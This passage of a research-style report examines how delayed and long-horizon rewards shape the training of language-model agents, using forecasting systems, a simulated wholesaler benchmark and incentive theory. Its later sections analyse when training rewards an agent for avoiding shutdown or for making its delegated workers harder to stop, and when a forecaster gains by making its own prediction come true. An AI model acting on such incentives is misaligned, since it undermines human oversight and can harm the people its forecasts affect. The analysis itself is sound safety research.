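π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

which is how likely the current policy is to take the action, divided by how likely the old one was. Suppose the old policy offered a discount in 5 percent of its emails and the current one does so in 50 percent. Each old record of a discount offer then counts ten times. The correction is right on average, but a few records carry most of the weight, so the estimate is noisy. The GRPO formula that Turtel and colleagues give contains this ratio for each token and clips it to between 0.8 and 1.2, to limit how far any one record can move the model. If the policy changes a lot during a long wait, more of the ratios will probably fall outside that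 range, and the old records will be less useful.

### FutureWorld

FutureWorld, Han and colleagues' live forecasting system, is an example with a wait of about a day. Each day it collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. About 2,047 questions a day pass its filters, and it keeps 500, balanced across subjects.

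At 20:00 the model searches the web and gives a probability for each question. It makes four separate attempts, and the system stores every search query, search result and forecast. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened, assigns the stored forecasts rewards based on the Brier score, and updates the model with GRPO. An answer without a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward.

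The model writes its search queries and its forecast before the wait, and a better query may turn up facts that change the best forecast. The gradient has one term for each query and one for the forecast, all multiplied by the same reward. A longer wait would add no terms. Training leaves the text of the search results out of the update because the model didn't write it.

The schedule suggests that the records are slightly stale. The model makes Tuesday's forecasts at 20:00, before it has learned from Monday's, because the system doesn't look up the outcomes of Monday's forecasts until 20:30.

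Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved a copy of each model before training and after each day, then tested all nine copies of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day. Over the eight days of training, accuracy generally rose, the Brier score improved, and calibration error (the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened) gradually fell. The paper plots these gains as curves but doesn't state their size in the text.

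Training also improved all three models' results on other kinds of question, including multiple-choice and numerical ones, in five days of tests on a separate benchmark. Some beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 with web search.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from rewards that arrive a day late. It doesn't show whether the delay helped, because the experiment had no comparison group that trained on similar questions without waiting.

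### Learning from questions that have already resolved

Turtel and colleagues had already trained a forecaster without waiting for outcomes. They used 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. For each one, they picked a random date when the question was still open and showed the model only news headlines from before that date. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led it to memorize the outcomes.

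On 1,265 later questions, with seven of its forecasts combined for each, the trained model had an average Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. The market's own prices were still much more accurate, with a score of 0.151.

*Future-as-Label* used the same approach, but each batch mixed questions that took from a few days to several weeks to resolve. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) considered waiting for events too slow, so they generated about 52,000 questions from old news articles. Their 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger ones.

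Han and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind gave the model its evidence in advance, so the model never learned to search for it. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) showed that trainers can also teach searching from the archive. Its model researched 2,113 resolved questions with tools that blocked anything published after a cut-off date 7 to 90 days before the outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

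The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues had left out any that were nearly settled according to the market. Even so, the result is better evidence of improved research habits than of strong forecasting.

They also hid market prices from the model. When they made the prices available, every model they tested scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. FutureWorld doesn't block prediction markets, so some of its gains may come from models learning to look up the odds.

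These experiments suggest a simple test for any late reward, which could be called the replay test. An experimenter replaces the wait with an archived outcome, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the training update changes. If it doesn't, the model learned nothing from the delay itself.

An archive of past outcomes can score any forecast that doesn't influence the event it predicts, because the event turns out the same way whatever the model predicts. An archive of sales emails contains results only for emails that somebody sent. To find out how a new email performs, the agent has to send it and wait, perhaps for three weeks. Once the result is in, though, the trainers could delete the dates of the email and the result from the record, and the training update would be the same.

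A model can still learn about time from the dates in an archive's questions, which are there whether or not anybody waits for the outcomes. For example, it might learn to be less certain about events that are further away.

Waiting has a practical advantage because an answer that doesn't exist yet can't leak. Answers leak easily from archives. Chandak and colleagues avoided online search engines because pages can change after their publication date and search rankings can reveal what happened. When they trained a model on questions without removing leaked answers, it got worse at forecasting.

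Leaks can also come from the choice of questions. Suppose that in March someone asks whether a minister will resign by December, and in June a researcher collects all resolved questions. This question is included only if the minister has already resigned, so every question of this type in the collection has the answer "yes". Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by using only questions that were originally due to close before they assembled it.

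### When a deadline changes the lesson

A live system has the same problem if it stops waiting too early. Over five days, FutureWorld couldn't find an outcome for an average of 35.65 percent of its questions by 20:30 the next day. In some cases the source hadn't published the result yet, and in others the event may have been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded these questions.

If late results are no different from prompt ones, discarding them only wastes data. At that rate, eight days of training would use about 2,570 of 4,000 questions. But if good results tend to arrive later or earlier than bad ones, the remaining data are biased.

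Suppose the sales agent sends email A to 1,000 customers and email B to another 1,000, and the trainers stop counting sales after a week. Of the customers who get email A, 10 percent buy, all within the week. Of those who get email B, 15 percent buy, but only a third of them do so within the week.

| | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the end | 100 | 150 |
| Sales within a week | 100 | 50 |
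| Recorded success rate | 10% | 5% |

The trainers count everyone who hasn't bought by the deadline as a failure, so B appears half as good as A. The agent learns to send A and gives up 50 sales for every 1,000 customers. More data won't help, because the recorded rates would stay the same.

With a cut-off, the objective is no longer the one at the start of this section. It is now

J_W(θ) = E[r(x, a) · 1(τ ≤ W)]

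where τ is the time the reward takes to arrive, W is the length of the window, and 1(τ ≤ W) equals 1 if the reward arrives within the window and 0 otherwise. Arrival time now affects which policy is best. Because the trainers count only the sales that come within a week, the training makes the agent more short-sighted than they intended.

Dropping the undecided customers, as FutureWorld drops unresolved questions, doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that customers who aren't interested say so within the week. The trainers would then have 50 sales and 850 refusals for B, a success rate of 5.6 percent, and A would still have the higher rate. Dropping works if refusals are as slow as sales. If only a third of B's refusals had arrived by then, as with its sales, the trainers would have 50 sales and about 283 refusals, which gives the correct 15 percent.

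Joulani and colleagues' bound for fixed distributions doesn't apply here because it requires delays to be independent of outcomes, and B's sales are slower than its refusals. Liotet describes later work on delays that depend on the reward. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) studies the extreme case in which the delay hides the best action's results from the agent.

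Advertisers face this problem when they count conversions, such as purchases that follow an ad. A customer who will buy next week looks the same as one who will never buy. If the advertiser knows from older campaigns that a third of sales arrive in the first week, it can divide the recorded rate by a third, which corrects B's 5 percent to 15 percent.

This correction needs a separate share for each email. If the trainers used the average share, two thirds, for both emails, they would estimate 15 percent for A and 7.5 percent for B, and would still choose the wrong one. A new email has no history for estimating its share, so at first the trainers would have to guess from similar emails or wait longer.

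Rewards that arrive in parts cause a similar bias. If customers pay for a subscription monthly and the trainers count only the first payment, a customer who stays for a year looks no better than one who cancels after a month. Liotet describes a method for such cases that assumes a maximum delay and a fairly even spread of payments. It counts payments that haven't arrived as zero, then adds a margin to the estimate so that the agent doesn't give up too soon on an action whose payments arrive slowly.

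Trainers can also keep a record open and correct its reward when late results come in. More simply, Han and colleagues look up answers for their benchmark a day later than they do in training, so that more questions have resolved. They leave longer delays in training to future work. Another option is to reward an early sign of success, such as a reply to the email, but the agent then learns to get replies, which may not lead to sales.

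## Many actions that depend on one another

If the sales agent writes a second email a week after the first, the value of the first depends on how good the second will be, as it did for email B. This value is usually written Q^π(s, a), which *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the expected final reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. In a one-step problem, no actions follow a, so π has no effect.

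Money shows the same dependence. Suppose the grocer has $300 on Monday. If it spends everything on stock, it makes a profit of $30. If it spends $200, it makes $20 and has $100 left for a delivery on Wednesday. Buying well on Wednesday earns another $25, and buying badly loses $15 on food that rots. Keeping the $100 is the better choice only if

20 + 25p − 15(1 − p) > 30

where p is the chance that the grocer buys well on Wednesday. This holds when p is above 0.625. Training therefore favours saving in a grocer that already buys well most of the time and discourages it in one that doesn't. As the grocer gets better at Wednesdays, the best choice on Monday changes. In general, training favours actions that leave later decisions well placed, given how the agent currently makes those decisions.

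### One reward for T actions

In the one-step case, the gradient was the average of r(x, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | x). For a run of T actions that share one final reward R, it is

∇J(θ) = E[R · (∇ log π_θ(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π_θ(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇ log π_θ(a_T | s_T))]

The sum arises because the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of each action and each response from the world, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The world's probabilities don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, which leaves one term for each of the agent's actions.

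Every term has the same multiplier, R. If the grocer has a good three weeks, training makes all 21 orders more likely, including the bad ones. Over enough runs the errors cancel, but the estimate from a single run is noisy, and the noise grows with T. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) bounds this noise, assuming that R lies between 0 and 1 and that the squared length of each term averages at most C. Before R multiplies them, the terms average zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The variance of the estimate from one run is therefore at most C × T.

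Dividing this variance by the squared length of the average gradient gives the noise scale. If it rises tenfold, trainers need about ten times as many runs per update to get an equally reliable direction. Wei and colleagues measured it for GRPO on two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot. When episodes became 40 times as long, going from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose 41-fold for the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold for the robot (from 144 to 4,032). *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also derives growth roughly proportional to episode length for language-model agents, under the assumption that terms from different turns are nearly uncorrelated. It notes that failed and unproductive actions can make a run much longer than the task requires, so a less skilled agent probably has to learn from noisier data.

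Much of the noise can come from actions that made no difference. Suppose the coin-tossing agent from the first section, whose first action alone decides whether it gets 1 or 0, acts 21 times. If each action has its own adjustable number in the network and the trainers subtract the average reward of 0.5, each run produces 21 pushes of equal size. The push on the first action always favours the good option, because training makes the good option more likely after a success and the bad option less likely after a failure. The other 20 pushes go in random directions.

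Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call this signal dilution. They define decision density as the fraction of turns at which the agent's choice affects the final reward, and they argue that density matters more than length. Their test environment allowed them to add irrelevant turns without changing the relevant ones. When one turn in 51 mattered, scoring each turn separately gave a signal-to-noise ratio 17 times that of a shared score, compared with 2.3 times when every turn mattered. The effect on learning was smaller. Training with the shared score took about twice as many steps as training with separate scores in the first case, and about the same number in the second. Nobody has yet measured decision density in a real language-model agent, so these results don't show how much of the grocer's noise would come from dilution.

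### Giving each step its own credit

The simplest remedy is to credit each action only with rewards that come after it. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) shows that this removes about half of the reward noise when rewards arrive throughout a run, without biasing the gradient. When the only reward comes at the end, the remedy changes nothing, because that reward comes after every action.

Another remedy is a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from each point in the run. An action then gets credit for how much the prediction changes. PPO uses a critic and GRPO doesn't. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better with small batches and that GRPO tended to catch up with large ones. For language models working at the command line, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 runs, and the methods tied at 2,048. If each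 run requires operating a real business for three months, batches will be small, and a critic helps most with small batches.

Li and colleagues get credit for single steps by going back and trying something else. Their method picks up to four decisions in a finished run, usually ones where the model was uncertain. For each, it restores the computer to the state it was in, makes the model take a different action and lets it carry on to the end. The credit for the original action is

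final reward of the original run − final reward of the alternative run

During training, this method applies this report's first test, whether a different action would have changed the outcome. Each comparison is still noisy because the later actions also differ. Even so, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way fixed 41.7 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects. Ordinary GRPO reached 36.7 percent in the same running time on the same hardware. The method needs an environment that trainers can restore easily, such as a code repository, so it doesn't suit tasks with effects they can't undo, such as emailing a customer.

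In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) assign credit without rerunning anything. They show the model the successful outcome and measure how likely each of its earlier actions now looks compared with the others in the run. Actions that fit the outcome better get more credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 77.6 percent under GRPO to 91.4 percent under this method, and on a simulated shopping site it rose from 66.1 to 73.8 percent. However, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, cautions that knowing the outcome doesn't separate luck from contribution. If the grocer stocked up on ice cream before a heatwave nobody had forecast, the order would look wise in hindsight.

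### A simulated wholesaler

Bansal and colleagues' SMB Bench simulates a produce wholesaler to test whether models can manage decisions like these. The model buys 18 to 20 kinds of produce for walk-in shoppers and for six restaurant and catering accounts. Each of the 90 mornings starts a new conversation, so the model's only information about earlier days comes from the business records and a notebook it keeps. It can order from suppliers and also switch on cover for an account, so that any missing goods are bought automatically at a local market for about two and a half times the wholesale price.

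One morning's choices affect later mornings. When shelves are empty, sales records understate demand because they leave out shoppers who found nothing to buy. Accounts that get short deliveries may order less in later weeks. Emergency purchases use up cash that the buyer needs for ordinary stock.

The 18 tasks cover six businesses, each in three versions. In the normal version, accounts keep ordering even after short deliveries. In the customer-loss version, an account whose deliveries fall 10 percent short for three weeks cuts its orders by two thirds. The supplier-shock version has the same sensitive accounts, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier becomes much more likely to deliver late or cancel. All three versions look identical on the first morning, so the model has to work out which one it is in, partly from the results of its own decisions.

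Bansal and colleagues chose these effects because ignoring them is expensive. They rejected four others, including a drop in the shelf life of produce, because too few of the stores lost much when a buyer ignored them. The results therefore apply to businesses where delayed effects matter a good deal, and such businesses may not be typical.

They tested 16 frontier models, usually three times on each task, and scored 859 runs. They compared the models with a fixed buying rule that estimates demand from the past 14 days and orders from the cheapest supplier. Only three models earned more than the rule on average. The table gives the average profit per quarter for those three, the rule and two other models.

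| Buyer | All 18 tasks | 6 normal tasks | 12 changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

A more elaborate script based on wholesalers' practices earned $10,795, so it was possible to do much better without knowing the future. Claude Opus 5.5 came within $650 of the rule in normal quarters but fell almost $8,000 behind when customers and suppliers could react. It struggled mostly with the delayed effects, whereas GPT-6 Luna lost money even without them.

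Models that noticed a delayed effect often failed to act on it in time. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters, from nine of the models, in which accounts reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4 percent), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. In 12 (3.7 percent of the 323), it also protected all six accounts within three days. Grok 4.7 identified this cause in 26 quarters but never acted on it in time.

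The 3.7 percent is not a success rate for all 323 quarters, because a model that had protected everyone from the start had little to diagnose. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, always had full cover by day 14 in the customer-loss version. But in the 69 quarters where models did write a diagnosis, they acted on it promptly and completely only about one time in six. Models also often failed to follow their own forecasts. In 107 of 136 cases where a model had written down how much of a product it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60 percent of that amount.

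In one run, Gemini 4 Argon made good use of delayed evidence. It covered two accounts on day 2 and left four uncovered. By day 10, orders from the four had fallen by about half, while the other two were ordering as usual. The model compared the two groups and covered the remaining four that morning.

The 859 runs add up to about 212 years of simulated trading. The agent makes about as long a chain of decisions as a real buyer but doesn't wait as long for the reward, so the benchmark can't show how a real three-month wait would affect training.

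### Daily scores that lowered the quarter's profit

Before training a model on the profit for the quarter, Bansal and colleagues tried scoring each morning's order on its own. They used a single product, onions, and compared each order's estimated benefit with that of the fixed rule's order. This turned a 90-day problem into a series of one-step problems, each with a quick reward and no need to share credit among hundreds of actions. The daily scores rose reliably, but profit over the full 90 days fell.

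The onion score left out how orders affect each other. Products share a truck, and suppliers charge a fee if the total order is too small. Stock bought today takes up space and ages, and all orders are paid for from the same cash. The score rewarded large onion orders, and some early models ordered so much that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter.

Suppose ten extra cases of onions add $40 to the daily score, but also use up money that would have bought tomatoes, which loses the business $60. A model that always buys the extra onions gains $40 a day by its own measure and costs the business a net $20 a day. More effective training would make this worse, since the model would learn to buy the extra onions sooner and do so more consistently.

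Daily scores needn't cause this problem. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues proved that trainers can spread a final reward over the steps of a run without changing the best policy, as long as the pieces always add up to the original total. The onion scores don't add up to the business's profit, but the daily changes in the value of the whole business would. The agent would still have to maximise their sum and not each day's figure separately. On Monday, the grocer that saves $100 makes $20 and the one that spends it makes $30, so saving looks worse judged by that day alone, even when it leads to more profit by Wednesday.

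An ideal daily score would avoid this. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that if each step's reward equals the change in the expected final total, no expected reward is left for later and each step can be judged by its own reward. Monday's score would then include what the saved $100 is likely to earn on Wednesday. But those earnings depend on what the agent will do on Wednesday, so whoever calculates the score first needs a good estimate of how the later decisions will turn out.

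### Training on the end of the quarter

In their main training study, Bansal and colleagues scored continuations by final profit. They took archived runs by frontier models on four of the businesses and restored the simulation to a morning between day 60 and day 85. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, then played out the rest of the quarter four times. A continuation scored 1 if it finished properly and made more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise.

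Starting late shortens the chain in the gradient to between 5 and 30 mornings. The four continuations also share the same past and the same future luck, so differences in their profit come from the model's own choices. Training consisted of only four updates of 16 continuations each. In half of the groups of four, all the continuations got the same score, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

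The test used a sixth business, kept out of all the earlier work, and covered 12 quarters with the trained model and 12 with the untrained one. Both versions had the same written instructions, including a rule to cover every account from the first day. The untrained model switched cover off again an average of 5.8 times per quarter, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one. The model's score for recognising the effects of empty shelves barely changed, from 84.7 to 85.6 percent, so the improvement was mainly in carrying out a policy it had already been given.

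The benefit to the business is much less certain. The average loss shrank from $5,984 to $4,495, an improvement of $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133. A rough 95 percent interval for the change runs from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better. The trained model also did better on the business the researchers had used for development, but only because one of the untrained model's runs failed and received a preset score of −$25,000. Among completed quarters there, the untrained model earned more.

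One reason for the weak effect on profit is that protecting customers is cheap only if the buyer already has enough stock. The trained model held 0.89 days of stock on average, while its suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver. It spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases at the local market, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190, and in 5 of the 12 quarters it ran out of money for them. About 90 percent of this spending was on goods the model could have bought earlier from a wholesaler. Bansal and colleagues suspect the cause was an instruction that limited how much stock to hold. Another cause may be that the training never included the first 60 mornings, when a buyer sets up the stock and cash that later decisions depend on.

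### When it pays to keep a budget, notes or the ability to act

The grocer's $100 was worth saving only because there was an order to place on Wednesday. The same reasoning applies to an agent's notes and to its ability to keep running:

1. Training strengthens an action only to the extent that the action tends to raise the reward credited to it.
2. Unspent money, notes and being switched on don't raise the reward by themselves. They affect what the agent can do later, or how well it does it.
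3. Keeping them therefore raises the reward only if the agent's later actions affect that reward.
4. If no later action affects it, keeping them gains nothing, and training discourages it whenever it has a cost.

Suppose the sales agent sends one email and then waits three weeks for the result. It has a notebook and $50 to offer as a discount, and its operator will switch it off an hour after it sends the email. Saving $20 or writing notes for later can't help, because the agent has no decisions left to make after the email. The customer is just as likely to buy if the agent has been switched off. If the agent used part of the email to argue against being switched off, it would probably sell less and get a lower reward. All of this would still be true if the wait were three years.

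The grocer, by contrast, misses 18 orders if someone switches it off at the end of day 3, so staying on is valuable if those orders would be better than whatever happens without it. In 15 of its 54 runs on SMB Bench, Gemini 4 Argon went at least 40 days without saving any notes, often because it tried to save too much at once and the system refused. Those runs scored far below the model's average. This isn't a controlled comparison, but low scores are what one would expect when the model starts each morning with no memory except its notes.

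Even when the effects of an agent's decisions simply add up, as with the messages to 21 customers, the agent can have a reason to stay on. If it can prevent a shutdown on day 3, the value of doing so depends on the 18 messages still to come. Once the last message has been sent, this reward no longer gives the agent a reason to stay on.

Formal work on instrumental convergence also attributes the advantage to an agent's later decisions. Thorstad describes a model in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. One room offers more freedom of movement, so it gives the agent more power, and shutdown gives the least. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines a convergent goal as a ranking of the sets of later decisions that an action leads to, so an agent with no later decisions has nothing to rank.

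*Instrumental Divergence* by Gallow treats one-off decisions separately from sequences of decisions. In a one-off decision between any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each option. In sequences, Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is somewhat biased towards options that leave it more choices later, but has no better than even odds of choosing to preserve itself. This fits Thorstad's objection that an agent won't always pursue a useful means. A trained agent's desires are unlikely to be random, as Gallow acknowledges, so the odds for a real system could be quite different.

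The second premise has exceptions. If the reward counts unspent money, as profit usually does, even an agent that acts once has a reason to save, though it has no use for the money afterwards. An agent whose one action starts other agents may also gain by protecting their budget and keeping them running. The first premise is about what training rewards, and a model that has learned to save money or avoid shutdown on longer tasks might do the same on a task with a single action.

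## One action with distant consequences

One action can keep changing the world for weeks, and the reward can depend on those changes. So training on single actions doesn't necessarily make an agent short-sighted, even though an agent that acts only once has no use for notes or for staying switched on.

Suppose the sales agent writes one email, and its reward is the number of sales after 21 days, minus refunds. An accurate email leads 12 customers in 100 to buy, and one of them later asks for a refund. An exaggerated email leads 20 to buy, but 12 of them ask for refunds in the third week. After seven days the exaggerated email is ahead by 20 sales to 12. After 21 days the accurate one is ahead by 11 to 8, so training favours it. The agent acts only on the first day, but its best choice depends on what customers will find out on day 15.

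### The incentivized episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the span over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of an action. The action's influence has to be causal. In his example, a model acts at t₁, the action brings in some gold coins at t₅, and at t₆ the trainers apply a gradient that depends on how many coins arrived. The incentivized episode therefore runs from t₁ to t₅.

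This definition doesn't require a second action. Carlsmith describes training in which the gradient for an action depends on its consequences a month later, and a model that ignores those consequences does worse. If the agent sends its email on 1 March and the trainers count sales and refunds on 22 March, all three weeks fall inside the incentivized episode, whether the agent sends 20 more emails or none.

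The delay between an action and its reward cannot be longer than the time left in the training run. If training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, no gradient can depend on anything that happens after 1 July, so the longest possible delay is six months for the first action and one week for an action on 24 June.

The definition leaves out rewards based on predictions. Suppose a manager reads the email on 1 March, estimates its sales after refunds and gives the reward that afternoon. If the estimates are good, the same email is still best, but the incentivized episode lasts only a few hours because the gradient arrives before the refunds happen. Carlsmith notes that trainers could use such predictions to produce a model that optimises over long periods. A short incentivized episode therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward favours short-sighted choices.

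Not everything inside the span matters. What a customer has for lunch on day 10 falls within the three weeks but has no effect on sales. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay suggested a related definition, in which the episode is roughly the region of time and space that encloses everything on a causal path between an action and its reward.

### What lies between the action and the reward

Causal influence diagrams can show such paths. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use one box for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward, and others for facts about the world. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes, and the other arrows show what directly affects what. Their results cover problems with a single decision, including contextual bandits.

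They say there is an instrumental control incentive on a fact X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some alternative decision d. Here o is what the agent observes and U is its reward. U_{X_d} is the reward the agent would get if X responded as though the decision had been d, while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. In other words, the agent's influence on X makes a difference to its reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward.

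Their example is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The program may therefore increase its reward by changing those opinions, for instance with posts that provoke strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward.

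In the sales example, the path runs from the email to the customer's beliefs, then to the purchase, the refund and the reward. The agent can have an incentive to influence every step. The diagram doesn't show how long each step takes, so it would look the same if refunds took three minutes.

Now add a box for whether the agent is still running on day 10. The agent has nothing left to do by then, so no arrow leads from this box to sales or refunds, and the agent has no incentive to influence it. The same separation appears in the formula for the average reward:

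E[r | x, a] = Σₛ P(s | x, a) R(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world on day 21, and R(s) is the reward in that state. The agent's later choices don't appear on the right-hand side, but P(s | x, a) accounts for everything that customers, competitors and the postal service do during the three weeks. A one-step problem thus encourages indifference to the agent's own later actions and to anything useful only through them, but not to later states of the world.

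Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these diagrams have limits. They don't show how strong an incentive is, and they depend on the arrows being correct, so leaving out an influence means missing an incentive. The results also describe optimal policies, which real training may not reach.

### A forecast that can't affect its event

When the forecaster privately estimates whether a bill will pass, the forecast and the event both affect the score, but the forecast does not affect the event.

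A forecaster scores better on events that are easier to predict. Even a perfect forecast has an average Brier penalty of 0.25 for an event with a 50 percent chance, compared with 0.0475 for one with a 95 percent chance. But a forecaster in a setting like FutureWorld can't make an event more predictable, so it can improve its expected score only by giving a more accurate probability.

The best forecast has to match the future on average, but the policy may not need to represent what causes that future. If all the questions are about July temperatures in Dallas, a table of past frequencies may be nearly as accurate as a weather model.

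### A published forecast that changes its event

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). The change may make the forecast wrong or make it come true.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a run on a bank. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the actual chance of a run is

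f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, which happens here at 10, 60 and 90 percent. A forecaster can honestly publish any of these values, because each matches the chance of a run once readers have seen the forecast.

A proper scoring rule is one under which an honest forecast gets the best expected score, provided the forecast can't affect the event. The Brier score is proper. Its average penalty is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), and the second part was out of the forecaster's hands when the event was independent. Here the forecaster can reduce it by making the event more certain. With the bank's formula, the numbers are:

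| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100 percent, which isn't quite accurate and makes a run almost certain. A forecast of 10 percent would be exactly right and the bank would probably survive, but the penalty would be higher.

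Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast that scores best under a proper scoring rule is almost never self-fulfilling. This result leaves aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the actual ones was 0.10.

A partial remedy exists for events with two outcomes. If the forecast's influence has a known limit, a proper scoring rule can be designed so that the best forecasts are arbitrarily close to self-fulfilling. But the stakes then have to vary enormously, which Oesterheld and colleagues compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. The rule also favours either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling probability, so the forecaster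 still has a reason to prefer one future over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

Changing the training procedure works better. The trainers can publish a forecast, see how often runs follow, move the forecast to that frequency and repeat. Each adjustment treats the outcome as fixed, so the forecaster gets no credit for making runs more or less likely. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50 percent settles at 10 percent, and one that starts at 70 percent settles at 90 percent. Both final forecasts match how often runs follow them, but the starting point determines whether the bank survives.

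GRPO may have a similar effect by accident. If a model makes four forecasts of one event and the trainers publish one, they still score all four against the same outcome. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score, which removes much of the gain in score that all four share when the event is more predictable.

Sometimes no single forecast can be correct. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast chance of a run is above 50 percent, and the actual chance is 10 percent with a rescue and 80 percent without. Any forecast above 50 percent is then too high, and any other forecast is too low. A conditional forecast, which gives both figures, can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies such forecasts, which the scorer checks once both the action and the outcome are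 known. Even so, a forecaster may still gain by misreporting if the regulator uses the forecast to decide.

If alarming forecasts about banks tend to score well, ordinary one-step training can make a forecaster more likely to produce them, even if its network doesn't represent depositors, queues or panics.

### One instruction that starts weeks of work

The third case is an action that sets other agents to work. Suppose the sales agent writes a plan for a three-week campaign, and a separate program carries it out. As with the grocer's ordering rule, writing the plan counts as one action, and everything the program does is part of the environment.

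Some recent systems have this structure, though their tasks are much shorter. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) trains a model to design a whole team of AI agents in a single decision. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes an idea for improving how a language model is trained. Another model turns the idea into code, a cluster of computers runs the experiment, and the result becomes the reward. Only the model that proposes the ideas learns from that reward.

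The reward favours instructions that lead to good results when these particular agents follow them. Si and colleagues gave a reward of zero whenever an experiment failed to run, and ideas with longer reasoning failed more often. During training, the model's reasoning became shorter and its ideas simpler. Its average reward on one of the two tasks rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but its best results showed no clear improvement. Although the policy took only one action, it adapted to what happened downstream, including the weaknesses of the agents that carried out its ideas.

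Delegation also brings back some of the incentives that a one-step problem otherwise removes. Suppose a campaign earns $1,000 if the program runs for all three weeks and $400 if someone stops it early, which happens 20 percent of the time. It earns $880 on average. A different plan makes the program harder to stop, which lowers the chance to 5 percent but costs $50. That plan averages $920 after the extra cost, so training favours it. The agent that wrote the plan still gains nothing by staying on itself, but it does gain by keeping its workers running, because its reward depends on their work.

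The number of an agent's own actions behind an outcome depends on which model is learning. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains a coordinating model that makes repeated decisions, while the agents under it stay frozen and count as part of its environment. A frozen copy of the planner would also count as part of the environment. If the trainers also updated the planner on the workers' actions, those actions would count as its own, and the problem would again involve many coupled decisions.

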